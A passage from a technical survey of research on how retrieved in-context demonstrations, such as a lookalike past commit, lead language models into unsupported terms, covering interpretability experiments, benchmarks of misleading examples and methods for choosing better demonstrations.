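| Top 20 | +0.047 | 0.035 | 1.3 | 0.001 to 0.012 |
| Top 50 | +0.069 | 0.036 | 1.9 | −0.020 to 0.011 |

The changes all favour the true answer, grow with the number of neurons and are larger than those for random neurons from the same layers. But none reaches two standard errors, so the data are also compatible with no effect. The largest change, 0.069, would raise the odds of the true token against the false one by only about 7%. Removing the demonstrations changes the models' answers far more, so most of the demonstrations' influence probably passes through other parts of the models.

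Li and colleagues describe the results only as consistent with a partly concentrated pathway in late layers. They note that removing demonstrations shortens the prompt and changes its format, which could affect the choice of neurons. The experiment is closest to misleading semantic transfer, because the model applies the method in the demonstrations to a question that needs a different one. It doesn't test identifier copying, and its invented rules are false, unlike the timeout commit.

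### The contribution of a span to each token

Chen and colleagues traced the influence of a whole span of the prompt instead of searching for particular heads or neurons. They used the same kind of matched prompts as in their measure of log-probability shifts. The prompts in one pair differ only in whether a rule asks for a Markdown list or JSON (a structured data format). In another pair, the evidence gives the year as either 2024 or 2029.

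For layer ℓ and token position i, the span's direct contribution through attention is

B(ℓ, i) = Σ_a Σ_s α_a(i, s) · u_a(s)

Here a indexes the layer's attention heads and s indexes the tokens in the span. The weight α_a(i, s) is head a's attention from position i to token s, and u_a(s) is the vector that the head transfers from s.

Write ΔB for the difference in this contribution between the two prompts. Write g for the gradient, which measures how sensitive the next token's log-probability is to a small change in B. The shift in log-probability is then

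δ = Σ g(ℓ, i) · ΔB(ℓ, i) + R

g · ΔB = ‖g‖ ‖ΔB‖ cos θ

The sum covers the selected layers and positions, and θ is the angle between the two vectors. The decomposition is first-order because it treats the effect of each contribution as linear. The remainder R contains the error from that approximation and any influence through other paths.

A span has a substantial direct effect only if its terms are large enough and mostly have the same sign. Suppose four layers contribute +1.5, +1.0, −1.2 and −1.1 to the log-probability of "retry". Each term is large, but the total is only 0.2. Smaller contributions of +0.6, +0.5, +0.4 and −0.1 would add up to 1.4.

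These two conditions follow almost directly from adding signed numbers, so the value of the analysis depends on how well the approximation works in real models. Chen and colleagues tested it in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The sizes of the estimated and actual shifts had median correlations of 0.85 to 0.94, and the total had the right sign in 77% to 97% of responses. The contributions were largest in the middle-to-late layers because each is the product of ΔB, which was close to zero in early layers and grew with depth, and g, which shrank.

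The researchers also measured how much of a span's effect they could recover. In one test, they took the difference that a span made to the residual stream, added it to the model's state on the matched prompt, and checked whether the model returned to its original choice of token. In another, they transferred only the direct attention contribution B and calculated how much of the log-probability shift it reproduced. The ranges cover the three models.

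| Recovery test | Rules | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original choice restored by the matching difference | 94–100% | 71–93% |
| Original choice restored by a difference from the wrong role | 5–31% | 4–35% |
| Log-probability shift recovered by direct attention | 73.5–88.3% | 85.9–93.9% |
| Log-probability shift recovered by changes in attention weights elsewhere | 0–0.8% | 0.4–1.9% |

Most of the effect therefore came directly from the span through attention. Demonstrations gave a similar result. The researchers kept the example inputs fixed and swapped which label belonged to which class, so the model had to infer the rule from the pairs. The label tokens alone accounted for 91% to 99% of the demonstrations' effect, and the input tokens for only 2% to 11%, partly because only the labels differed between the two prompts. If the result holds for commit messages, copied names and purposes would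 come mainly from the old message, even though retrieval selected that message because of its diff.

### Representing a passage's role without following it

The same sentence in a prompt can be an instruction, a piece of evidence or a distraction. Chen and colleagues kept each sentence fixed, changed only the surrounding description of its purpose, and trained a simple classifier to identify that purpose from the model's activations. The classifier also worked on new wordings of the prompt, so the activations contained information about the sentence's purpose.

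The model may contain this information without using it. Halawi and colleagues similarly note that such classifiers can often extract an answer from a large vector, but that this doesn't show that the answer affects the output. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested whether a passage's role determined the model's choice.

One experiment gave the models two sources that disagreed about a fact and marked one as primary. The models preferred the primary source's answer in only 28% to 35% of cases, compared with 20% to 26% when the prompt contained neither claim. Even so, weakening the primary source's contribution greatly reduced its answer's advantage over the alternatives, which shows that the source affected the probabilities even though it often didn't determine the answer.

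Something similar could happen in the retry-limit example. After "Increase", the query diff supports "retry" and the old message supports "timeout". The model's activations might represent the old message as only an example of style, but the model would still write "timeout" if the support for "retry" were too weak. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment used two competing sources of evidence rather than a query and a demonstration.

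### Reversing failed choices

Chen and colleagues used the margin again to test how much support a token needs, this time measuring it between the token's log-probability and that of its strongest competitor. When the models had chosen the token supported by the evidence, removing the evidence's attention contribution changed 44% to 57% of those choices, compared with at most 9% for unrelated text. In the tests with rules, removing the rule's contribution changed 77% to 84% of choices, compared with 17% to 32% for unrelated text.

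They then tried to correct the models' wrong choices by adding the span's contribution again, multiplied by a strength β. These results combine all three models.

| Type of failure | Average margin at the start | Correct token chosen at β = 2 | At β = 4 | At β = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence, constructed tasks | −3.0 | 43.7% | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Evidence, real hallucinations | −5.4 | 17.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
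| Explicit rules | −14.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The real hallucinations came from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which annotators had marked claims that the supplied documents did not support. At β = 4, the share of continuations that stated the supported fact also rose, from 28.8% to 57.5%. A random vector of the same length led to the correct token in 5% of cases, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the improvement.

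The size of the initial deficit helps to explain why the explicit rules never recovered. A margin of −3.0 means that the leading competitor is about 20 times as probable as the correct token, while a margin of −14.6 means that it is about 2 million times as probable. If S is the increase in margin per unit of β, the predicted strength needed to reverse a choice is

β* = −m / S

where m is the initial margin. With m = −3 and S = 1.5, for example, β* is 2. In failures with labelled demonstrations, this formula separated the cases well: at β = 1, the correct label won in 59.5% of the cases where β* was at most 1, and in 0.4% of the rest.

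The experiments with evidence are most relevant to prior-driven terms, because they show that a model can fail to output a supported fact that is in the prompt, and that adding support can sometimes correct this. They are less relevant to invented reasons, because a diff that contains no reason provides no correct contribution to strengthen. The experiments with demonstrations are more relevant to copying and semantic transfer, but the models in them produced only single labels.

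Correcting the final fact may also come too late. When the researchers removed the evidence's contribution throughout an answer, the first changed token came before the fact in 84% to 87% of cases, typically six to eight tokens earlier. In a commit message, the choice between "Increase" and the old message's "NET" as the first word could therefore matter as much as the later choice between "retry" and "timeout".

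The same method could trace the commit-message error directly. Researchers could use the buffer-size rewrite suggested for the test of origin, keeping the query diff and the opening "Increase" fixed. They could then measure how much of the shift towards "timeout" comes from the old message, the old diff and other routes. Repeating this with a different ticket number would test identifier copying separately.

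## Controlled tests of misleading demonstrations

A direct way to find out whether a demonstration causes errors is to change it, keep the query the same and see whether the output changes. Several research groups have done this, but none used commit messages. Most scored each answer as right or wrong, and in some tests the model could only choose between two labels. These experiments can show that a demonstration misled a model, but not how often a model adds an unsupported term to free text, or whether the term came from copying, semantic transfer or the prior. A single right-or-wrong score would also miss that a commit message is partly right, for example when it gives the new retry limit correctly but cites the wrong ticket.

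### Correctness and utility

The experiment most relevant to the timeout commit comes from Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, because all of their demonstrations have correct outputs. They distinguish a demonstration's correctness from its utility, which is the amount by which the error rises when someone removes it:

U(i) = R(D without i) − R(D)

Here D is the set of demonstrations, i is one of them, and R is the model's average error on the queries. If the error rate is 10% with the demonstration and 7% without it, the utility is −3 percentage points, so the demonstration does harm.

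A demonstration's correctness depends only on its input and output, while its utility also depends on the other demonstrations, the queries and how error is measured. The timeout commit's ticket format and phrasing raise overlap with the developer's wording, so the commit could have positive utility if error is measured as a lack of overlap. It could have negative utility if error is measured as the number of unsupported terms.

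### Reversed sentiment in correct demonstrations

In their main test, Qiu and colleagues asked models to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The sentences came from a version of SST-2, a standard collection. The researchers edited some demonstrations to reverse the sentiment and updated the labels to match. For example, changing "can" to "can't" in "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" turned the sentence from positive to negative.

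Each prompt contained 32 demonstrations and repeated the instruction to label the sentiment. The researchers varied the number of edited demonstrations from 0 to 32, left the queries unchanged and averaged accuracy over 100 random runs. In a control test, they replaced the demonstration sentences with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east."

| Model | Zero-shot | 32 original demonstrations | Half edited | All edited | All replaced by neutral facts |
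|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 98.2% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 97.3% | 95.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 87.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 96.6% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
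| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

Llama-2-7B did little better than guessing when all 32 demonstrations were edited, even though every label in its prompt was correct. The paper's main text gives 96.4% and 98.2% as the starting points for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but the full results list those figures as zero-shot scores. Both models therefore did far worse with the edited demonstrations than with none.

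The neutral-fact control helps separate the harm from the edits from the harm of losing useful examples. Llama-2-7B lost 43 points when all the demonstrations were edited and 14 when all were neutral facts, so the lack of relevant examples might explain about a third of its decline. Llama-3.1-8B lost 33 points with the edits but only 4 with the neutral facts.

Larger models usually lost less accuracy, and the largest recent ones lost almost none. There were exceptions, such as Llama-2-70B, which lost more than Llama-2-13B. The test was also easy, since most models scored close to 100% with the original demonstrations, and the zero-shot scores are all consistent with a test set of just 110 sentences. Such a test would easily miss small effects on strong models.

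Qiu and colleagues also tested the reverse mismatch, giving models edited queries after 32 original demonstrations. Some models that had seemed robust did badly. Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 100% on the original queries even with every demonstration edited, fell from 79.1% zero-shot to 37.3% on the edited queries. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 84.5% to 46.1%. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B improved slightly. That a model resists one kind of mismatch is therefore only weak evidence that it will resist another.

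### Contextual evidence shift

Qiu and colleagues explain these results as a "contextual evidence shift". In their account, the model uses the demonstrations to infer what the inputs are like, which features matter and how to treat distractions, as well as the task itself. If many demonstrations reverse a positive phrase with "can't", the model may infer that inputs usually contain a reversal and apply one to a query that has none.

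The account can be written as a mixture. Let wᵢ be the influence of demonstration i on the prediction, with all the influences adding up to 1, and let m be the total influence of the edited demonstrations. If the model weights every demonstration equally, m is simply the share that the researchers edited. Removing one edited demonstration with influence w changes m to

m′ = (m − w) / (1 − w)

This lowers m by w(1 − m)/(1 − w). For small changes, the demonstration's utility is therefore approximately

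U ≈ − [w(1 − m) / (1 − w)] · dR/dm

The derivative dR/dm is the rate at which the error rises with the influence of the edited demonstrations. When it is positive, an edited demonstration has negative utility even though its label is correct.

Llama-2-7B's error rose from 5.0% with half the demonstrations edited to 43.1% with all of them edited, an average slope of 76 percentage points per unit of m. If 24 of the 32 demonstrations are edited and all 32 have equal influence, m is 0.75 and w is 1/32. Removing one edited demonstration then lowers m by 0.008, so its utility is about −0.6 percentage points. This is an estimate because Qiu and colleagues report accuracy for whole sets of demonstrations.

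The theory is hard to refute because the influences are difficult to measure, and a suitable choice of them could fit almost any result. But it predicts that edited demonstrations help with edited queries. When the researchers switched from 32 original demonstrations to 32 edited ones, accuracy on edited queries rose for 11 of the 15 models. Llama-2-7B, for example, improved from 48.0% to 88.7%.

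However, six of the 15 models, including Llama-2-7B, still did worse on these queries with 32 edited demonstrations than with none. Qwen3.5-2B's score fell from 58.2% with no demonstrations to 15.8% with 32. The demonstrations matched the queries, so a mismatch can't explain these drops. The edited sentences may themselves have been confusing. Qiu and colleagues call their formula an explanatory abstraction, which seems right.

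### Similarity scores and position

The edits that reversed the sentiment hardly affected the usual measures of similarity. The original and edited sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.919 and an average Jaccard overlap of 0.872. When the researchers used BM25 to rank the original and edited sentences separately for each query, an average of 93% of the top eight examples were the same in both rankings.

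These measures would therefore have given a retrieval system little indication that the sentiment had reversed. The paper does not report the cosine similarity of unrelated sentences, so it is hard to judge how high 0.919 is. The BM25 result is easier to interpret and supports the earlier point that a text can keep almost the same rank even when the part that matters changes.

Edits also seemed to do more harm when they closely resembled the original. In another test, Qiu and colleagues paired a short original, "this film is wonderful", with a much longer negative version. When such versions replaced only a small share of the demonstrations, accuracy fell less than it did with closer edits. They suggest that models are less able to discount an edited example when it keeps the form of the original. But the researchers did not retrieve examples for each query, so the edited examples resembled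 other demonstrations and not necessarily the query. An example chosen because it resembles the query, such as the timeout commit, might well have a stronger effect.

The researchers also tested whether the position of the edited demonstrations mattered. The table shows the accuracy when they edited 24 of the 32.

| Position of the edited demonstrations | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
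| First 24 | 81.1% | 83.4% | 89.8% |
| Middle 24 | 74.8% | 95.9% | 93.5% |
| Last 24, nearest the query | 77.6% | 97.1% | 95.4% |
| Random | 88.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that smaller models are especially sensitive to the demonstrations nearest the query. This fits Llama-2-7B, which did worst with edits in the middle or at the end, but not Llama-3.1-8B or the even smaller Qwen2.5-3B, which did worst with edits at the beginning. The comparison with random positions is also uncertain, because Llama-2-7B scored 8 points lower (80.3%) in the main experiment under what appears to be the same condition.

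*From Compression to Expression* (2025) reports that errors in later demonstrations do more damage than errors in earlier ones, and that adding correct demonstrations after an error gradually reduces its effect. The study used incorrect input-output pairs, so its results may not apply to correct but misleading ones. These experiments do not support a general rule about where a doubtful demonstration does the least harm.

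### Distracting details in logic and arithmetic

For logic and arithmetic, Qiu and colleagues added distractions to the demonstrations but kept the answers unchanged. The logic problems came from ProverQA, a set of questions that require several steps of deduction. If a problem said that Alice was a famous musician, an edited version might add that Bob was one too. The edited versions also gave the facts in a different order. The table shows results for the hardest problems, with eight demonstrations in each prompt.

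| Model | Zero-shot | Original demonstrations | All edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3% | 75.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5% | 74.5% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3% | 75.2% | 71.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0% | 87.1% | 86.6% |

The edits usually made the demonstrations less helpful without making them harmful overall. Across 12 models and three levels of difficulty, the edited demonstrations beat the zero-shot prompt in 33 of 36 comparisons. Comparing them only with the original demonstrations would have shown the decline but missed this remaining benefit. In two of the three exceptions, the model had already done worse with the original demonstrations than with none.

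The researchers added irrelevant numbers to the arithmetic demonstrations, such as the weight of some marbles when the question asked only how many there were. On the more complex problems, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2% with all 16 demonstrations edited, while the two larger Llama-2 models improved slightly. On the simpler problems, Llama-2-70B fell from 73.5% to 67.1% and Llama-2-13B rose slightly. The written solutions ignored the extra numbers, so the demonstrations could have taught the models to do the same. However, the test could not measure that benefit because the queries had no irrelevant numbers.

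### A false rule in FakeContext-Bench

The neuron experiment in Qwen3-4B used FakeContext-Bench, a benchmark of false rules. Li and colleagues built it from 700 false theories in seven subjects, including physics, statistics and history. They based 200 on real pseudoscience from the internet and wrote the other 500 in a similar style. Each theory has five versions, for a total of 3,500 items.

In the example about force, the user presents the false formula as a personal theory and claims to have checked it repeatedly. In the last question, the user asks for the "actual" force on a real object. Nothing in the prompt identifies the theory as false, so the model has to decide whether the theory applies.

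Every item has a realistic answer and a different answer that follows from the false rule. The main score is the Reality Rate:

Reality Rate = N_R / (N_R + N_C)

N_R is the number of realistic answers and N_C is the number that match the false rule. The formula leaves out all other answers, so unrelated mistakes do not count as following the demonstrations.

| Model | Realistic answer | False rule's answer | Other | Reality Rate |
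|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.57% | 40.43% | 10.00% | 55.08% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.31% | 49.71% | 9.97% | 44.78% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.17% | 53.23% | 7.60% | 42.39% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.37% | 54.51% | 8.11% | 40.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.40% | 56.54% | 10.06% | 37.13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.86% | 81.94% | 5.20% | 13.56% |

Even the best of these models followed the false rule in about 40% of its answers. Stronger models have come out since, but there seem to be no published scores for them yet.

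A program scores each response by searching for the two answers and, if both appear, for the model's final conclusion. To check the program, Li and colleagues had people judge 100 responses that contained both answers. The program gave the same result for all 43 responses that they judged to follow the false rule, but for only 47 of the 54 that they judged realistic. It may therefore slightly understate the Reality Rate of models that often discuss both answers. Some models may also have treated the question as an exercise in the user's own theory, although the word "actual" suggests that it was about reality.

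The demonstrations had more influence than the statement of the theory. In Qwen3 base models, which had no instruction training, removing only the demonstrations raised the Reality Rate by an average of 29.83 percentage points. Removing only the statement raised it by 7.53 points, and removing both raised it by 43.82.

The four Qwen3 models with exact published scores had Reality Rates of 24% to 28% on the full prompts. With both parts removed, the average would therefore have been only about 70%. This suggests that the models often gave the false rule's answer even without misleading context, perhaps because many of the theories imitate common mistakes. A low Reality Rate therefore reflects both the prompt's influence and errors the model would have made anyway.

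This benchmark comes closer to measuring unsupported terms than the sentiment test does, because it records whether a wrong answer matches what the demonstrations imply. But its rules are false, whereas the timeout commit's message is true, so the scores don't measure how often a model would describe a retry change as a timeout change.

### Why larger models resisted one test and not the other

The two studies seem to disagree about whether larger models do better. With the edited demonstrations of Qiu and colleagues, they usually did. On FakeContext-Bench, the Reality Rate fell from 27.58% for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 24.12% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Over the same range, the score on ICLEval, a test of ordinary in-context learning, rose from 44.85% to 72.25%. Almost all of the fall in the Reality Rate came between the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, so it is safer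 to conclude that size did not help than that it steadily hurt.

The most likely explanation is that the tests require different abilities. In the sentiment test, the original and edited demonstrations all follow the same rule, and that rule gives the right answer to the query. A model that understands negation better can see that "can't say this film is wonderful" is negative without also labeling positive sentences as negative. In FakeContext-Bench, the rule in the demonstrations gives the wrong answer, so a model that is better at finding the rule is also better at calculating that wrong answer. To answer correctly, the model also has to judge that the rule does not apply.

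Older experiments support the idea that larger models follow demonstrations more closely. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested this by swapping the labels in the demonstrations. Large models followed the swapped labels over their prior knowledge, while small models' accuracy changed little.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer a mathematical explanation based on simplified models. In one setting, a single attention layer learns to fit straight-line relationships, and its size is the number r of input directions that it can use. Let λᵢ be the variance of the inputs in direction i, with the largest variance first, and let N be the number of demonstrations in each training prompt. Up to a constant factor, the best model of size r gives direction i the weight

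vᵢ = N / ((N + 1)λᵢ + λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) for i ≤ r, and vᵢ = 0 for i > r

Here d is the total number of directions. A small model ignores the less important directions and any noise in them, while a large model uses them all and is more easily affected by noise. This fits the results with swapped labels but does not predict that large models are more robust in the sentiment test. That may be because the simplified model has no equivalent of a large model's better understanding of a sentence.

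The effect of size can also reverse as models improve. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a test called Hindsight Neglect, in which models judge whether someone was right to take a bet. In all ten demonstrations, people win the good bets and lose the bad ones. The query describes a bad bet that the person won, such as one with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. The demonstrations are all correct, but they also fit the false rule that taking a bet was right if the person won.

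The smallest models guessed. Many larger ones picked up the false rule and did worse than guessing, but GPT-4 did well. For a related group of tasks, McKenzie and colleagues suggest that models first learn an easier task that resembles the real one, and can do the real task only when they are larger. The largest models in the sentiment test may have reached this later stage, while those tested on FakeContext-Bench may not have.

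Training is another possible reason for the difference. Qiu and colleagues tested models trained to follow instructions, while the comparison of Qwen3 sizes used base models. A base model mainly continues a text, and after three examples of a false formula, a fourth is a plausible continuation. The scores of the leading models don't show which reason is correct, because those models differ in much more than size.

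The timeout error is more like the sentiment test, because the query diff contains the evidence for the right answer. Stronger models should therefore be better at avoiding it. This may not hold for the ticket number. A stronger model could recognise more reliably that the project's messages begin with a ticket number, but then find no ticket in the query. It might leave the number out, copy the old one or invent one, and these experiments don't show which is most likely.

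### Wrong outputs in text generation

Earlier research on faulty demonstrations mostly used classification tasks, where models often performed well despite wrong labels. In *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that wrong outputs in demonstrations do much more damage when the model has to write its answer. They mainly tested Llama-2-7B, using six datasets that covered question answering, reading comprehension and code generation. (This group is separate from the Gao and colleagues who studied demonstrations for Codex.)

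One of their examples shows a model copying a term that the query doesn't support. The query states that all living things are built of cells and asks for their smallest structural unit. The only demonstration asks a similar question about organs. When the demonstration gave the correct answer, "Cells", the model answered "Cells". When the researchers changed the demonstration's answer to "Earth" or "tissues", the model gave that word instead. The paper does not report how many of the wrong answers in the full experiment were copies like these.

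The researchers then replaced up to 60% of the outputs in the pool with either unrelated text from another task or a related but false answer written by GPT-4. The table compares randomly chosen demonstrations with those whose inputs were most similar to the query, when 60% of the pool had unrelated outputs. The scores are percentages of answers that matched the reference exactly.

| Dataset | Random, correct pool | Random, 60% corrupted | Most similar, correct pool | Most similar, 60% corrupted |
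|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.51 | 4.23 | 20.25 | 5.90 |
| WebQ | 20.37 | 4.83 | 30.16 | 8.00 |
| SQuAD | 56.50 | 26.20 | 56.97 | 29.10 |
| SCIQ | 68.15 | 28.21 | 68.62 | 29.31 |
| GeoQuery | 27.97 | 14.10 | 44.17 | 9.96 |
| NL2Bash | 27.91 | 8.95 | 35.71 | 9.95 |

On GeoQuery, where the model turns questions about geography into formal queries, retrieval went from 16 points ahead of random demonstrations to 4 points behind. On the other datasets it stayed slightly ahead. False answers that were related to the question did less damage. With 60% of these, retrieval on GeoQuery still scored 34.90, compared with 26.25 for random demonstrations. The GeoQuery reversal is therefore better evidence about very poor pools of demonstrations than about retrieval in general.

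Gao and colleagues also tested GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, on two classification tasks. Wrong labels hardly affected accuracy with random demonstrations but reduced it considerably with similar ones. This agrees with the copying effect that Lyu and colleagues found.

In a commit history, the equivalent of a corrupted output would be a message that misdescribes its diff. This is a real risk because many developers write poor messages. However, checking messages against their diffs would not remove the timeout commit, because its message is accurate.

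In later work, Askari, Gupta and colleagues (2025) studied how to choose demonstrations from a pool with wrong labels (*Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions*). *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) treats wrong labels as a way to make a prompt unlike the model's training text. It relies on the finding by Gao and colleagues that models assign a lower probability to demonstrations with wrong outputs. *From Compression to Expression* found that performance held up well when fewer than 40% of the demonstrations were wrong.

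*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that models trained to reason at length before answering also go wrong easily when their prompts contain irrelevant material. The irrelevant material in the paper, such as unrelated documents and old conversations, has no solved examples for the model to imitate, so the finding is only indirectly relevant to demonstrations.

### Large numbers of examples in code translation

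Adding more examples to a prompt does not always improve the output, even though it may dilute a misleading one. In *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails*, Rafiei Oskooei, Cosdan and colleagues (2025) tested how the number of examples affects the translation of programs between six languages, including Java, Python and Go. They collected 90,000 translations from three Gemini models, using 0, 5, 25, 125 or 625 randomly chosen examples.

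The share of translations that compiled peaked with 5 to 25 examples. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, it rose from 53.8% with no examples to 61.8% with 25, then fell to about 56% with 625. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it rose from 57.4% to 61.8%, then fell to about 58%. Gemini 1.5 Flash's overlap with the reference translations kept rising slightly up to 625 examples, even though fewer of its translations compiled after 25.

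Compiling is also a weak test of correctness. When the models translated Python into C++, 97% of the results compiled, but only 475 of 2,899 behaved like the original program. Programs crashed or gave wrong results more often as the number of examples grew beyond 25. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues suggest that the extra examples added noise or conflicting signals. However, the prompts with 625 examples averaged more than 550,000 tokens, so the models may have had trouble with the length itself. The examples were also random, so the results reveal little about close lookalikes.

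A single example may make hardly any difference in code tasks. In *PROBE* (2026), a test of code generation in five programming languages, adding one example changed the average success rate in each language by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The example could still have improved some programs and made others worse, with the effects canceling out in the average.

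## Remedies in choosing the examples

The same demonstration can help with one query and harm another, so many proposed remedies change how the software chooses demonstrations for each query. In the retry-limit example, the aim would be to put the download commit in the prompt instead of the timeout commit, or to include neither. Researchers have tested most of these methods on tasks with short, easily checked answers, and none of the studies counted unsupported terms in commit messages.

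### Matching on the relevant change

The timeout commit ranked first because of its unchanged lines, so one remedy is to find the relevant change before searching. CAMGen does part of this by asking a language model to identify the diff's "core entities", the classes or functions that contain the main change. It then collects code that depends on these entities or does related work, adds similar past commits from the project, and generates a message from all of this.

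However, the core entities affect only which code CAMGen chooses. It still retrieves past commits by comparing whole diffs, weighting BM25 and embeddings equally as CoRaCMG does, so it could select the timeout commit just as easily. The additional code might help the model understand the retry change, but the misleading example would still be in the prompt.

In the CAMGen paper, Xiong and colleagues tested each kind of context with DeepSeek-V3.2. They measured BLEU on 1,000 commits, and three people rated the messages for 50 of those commits from 0 to 4. The table shows the ratings for how accurately and fully a message described the main change and whether it gave a coherent reason consistent with the code.

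| Context added to the diff | BLEU | Description of the change | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.92 | 2.65 | 2.30 |
| Code linked by dependencies | 11.01 | 2.78 | 2.41 |
| Code with a related function | 10.96 | 3.05 | 2.73 |
| Past commits | 12.30 | 2.96 | 2.59 |
| Both kinds of code | 11.06 | 3.17 | 2.85 |
| Both kinds of code and past commits | 13.05 | 3.34 | 3.05 |

Past commits raised BLEU the most, but functionally related code raised the ratings the most. This fits the earlier evidence that old messages raise BLEU largely by supplying wording. However, past commits also improved both ratings, even when the model already had both kinds of code. If past commits often led the model to invent reasons, the raters did not penalise this enough to lower the average ratings. The raters could search the project's code as it stood before and after each change, so they should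 have caught some false reasons, though they could still have accepted a plausible one.

The comparison does not show how much the core entities contributed, because every version with related code used them. Replacing them with randomly chosen functions from the same diff would test this. The identification is also imperfect, since the better of two models found exactly the right set of entities in 77 of the 100 commits that the researchers labelled by hand. In one failure, a commit to Apache Airflow removed outdated naming functions from a component that runs jobs. CAMGen picked out a helper function that had changed only as a consequence, and its message described renamed helpers. Xiong and colleagues did not test CAMGen with lookalike commits, and their analysis of low-scoring messages has no category for misleading past commits.

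Searching for past commits by core entity would not fix the retry-limit example either. The query and the timeout commit both change the function `send_request`, so they have the same core entity, while the download commit changes a different function. The search would have to compare something more specific, such as the edited lines or a description of the edit.

### Describing the input before the search

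An, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Based Few-Shot Selection for In-Context Learning*, search by description. Their method, Skill-KNN, has three steps:

1. People describe the skills needed to solve 16 examples.
2. GPT-3.5-Turbo uses these as demonstrations and writes similar descriptions for the rest of the pool and for each query.
3. An embedding model compares the descriptions, and the software selects the four examples whose descriptions are closest to the query's.

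The researchers worked mainly on text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a question into a database query. One question asks how many different colleges the players of a certain football team come from. Searching with this question tends to find other questions about teams and players. A description that mentions only joining two tables and counting distinct values instead finds questions that need the same operations.

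On Spider, a standard text-to-SQL test, GPT-4 wrote a correct query in 76.1% of cases with random examples, 76.7% with examples chosen by comparing the questions, and 81.3% with Skill-KNN. Choosing examples by ordinary similarity was therefore hardly better than choosing them at random on this task. Part of Skill-KNN's advantage may come from extra information, because the model that wrote the descriptions was given the database's layout, while the ordinary search used only the questions. On a set of school mathematics problems, an older model improved less, from 69.9% with ordinary similarity to 71.0% with Skill-KNN.

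An and colleagues also used a version of Spider with altered databases, questions or required queries. With one older OpenAI model, choosing examples by ordinary similarity did worse than random selection on two of the three kinds of alteration, while Skill-KNN beat random selection on all three. This is evidence that Skill-KNN relies less on surface features. But the researchers altered the test cases and did not add misleading lookalikes to the pool of examples.

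For commits, the software would describe each old diff once and make one additional model call for each new one. The descriptions in the retry-limit example might be as follows:

| Commit | Possible description |
|---|---|
| Query | Allow more attempts before a request fails |
| Timeout commit | Wait longer for a reply |
| Download commit | Allow more attempts before a download fails |

The download commit is now the closest match. The method would fail if the model described all three changes as "increase a limit in network code", or if it misread the query. An and colleagues expect less benefit on tasks that need only surface similarity, and writing commit messages is partly such a task because they follow a project's format. For example, the download commit's message has no ticket number, so it would be a better guide to the new message's content than to its opening.

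### Training a retriever on the model's own probabilities

Similarity is only a stand-in for a demonstration's utility. Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, trained a retriever to estimate something closer to it. For each training input x with correct output y, they collected 50 candidate examples whose outputs resembled y. They then scored each candidate e by the probability that a language model gave to the correct output:

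s(e) = P(y | e, x)

The five candidates with the highest scores became positive examples and the five with the lowest became negative ones. The retriever learned to place an input's vector close to those of its positive examples and away from those of its negative ones. At test time it is as fast as an ordinary embedding search, because the slow scoring happens only during training.

The researchers tested the retriever on three tasks that turn requests or questions into formal instructions. Accuracy rose from 26.0% with the best earlier method to 31.9% on the first task, from 57.0% to 64.2% on the second, and from 51.4% to 54.3% on the third. When they applied the scoring directly to the test cases, which requires knowing the answers, accuracy reached 43.1%, 71.6% and 73.7%, so the retriever achieved only part of the improvement possible with the scoring.

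The negative examples resemble the correct output but do little to make it more probable. The timeout commit, by contrast, resembles the query's input, and Rubin and colleagues did not test that case separately. They also scored each example alone, although the model later sees several together.

With commit messages, this score could favour the timeout commit. Suppose the developer's real message was "NET-431: Increase retry limit to avoid lost requests". The table gives invented probabilities for the two parts of this message.

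| Demonstration | "NET-431:" | Rest of the message | Whole message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout commit | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| Download commit | 0.000001 | 0.10 | 0.0000001 |

The download commit makes the description of the change five times as probable as the timeout commit does. But the timeout commit shows the ticket format, so its total score is 200 times as high, and the retriever would learn to prefer it. Removing ticket numbers from the messages before scoring them would reverse the ranking. A utility score based on the developer's exact wording therefore rewards style as well as accuracy.

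### Utility measured on robot tasks

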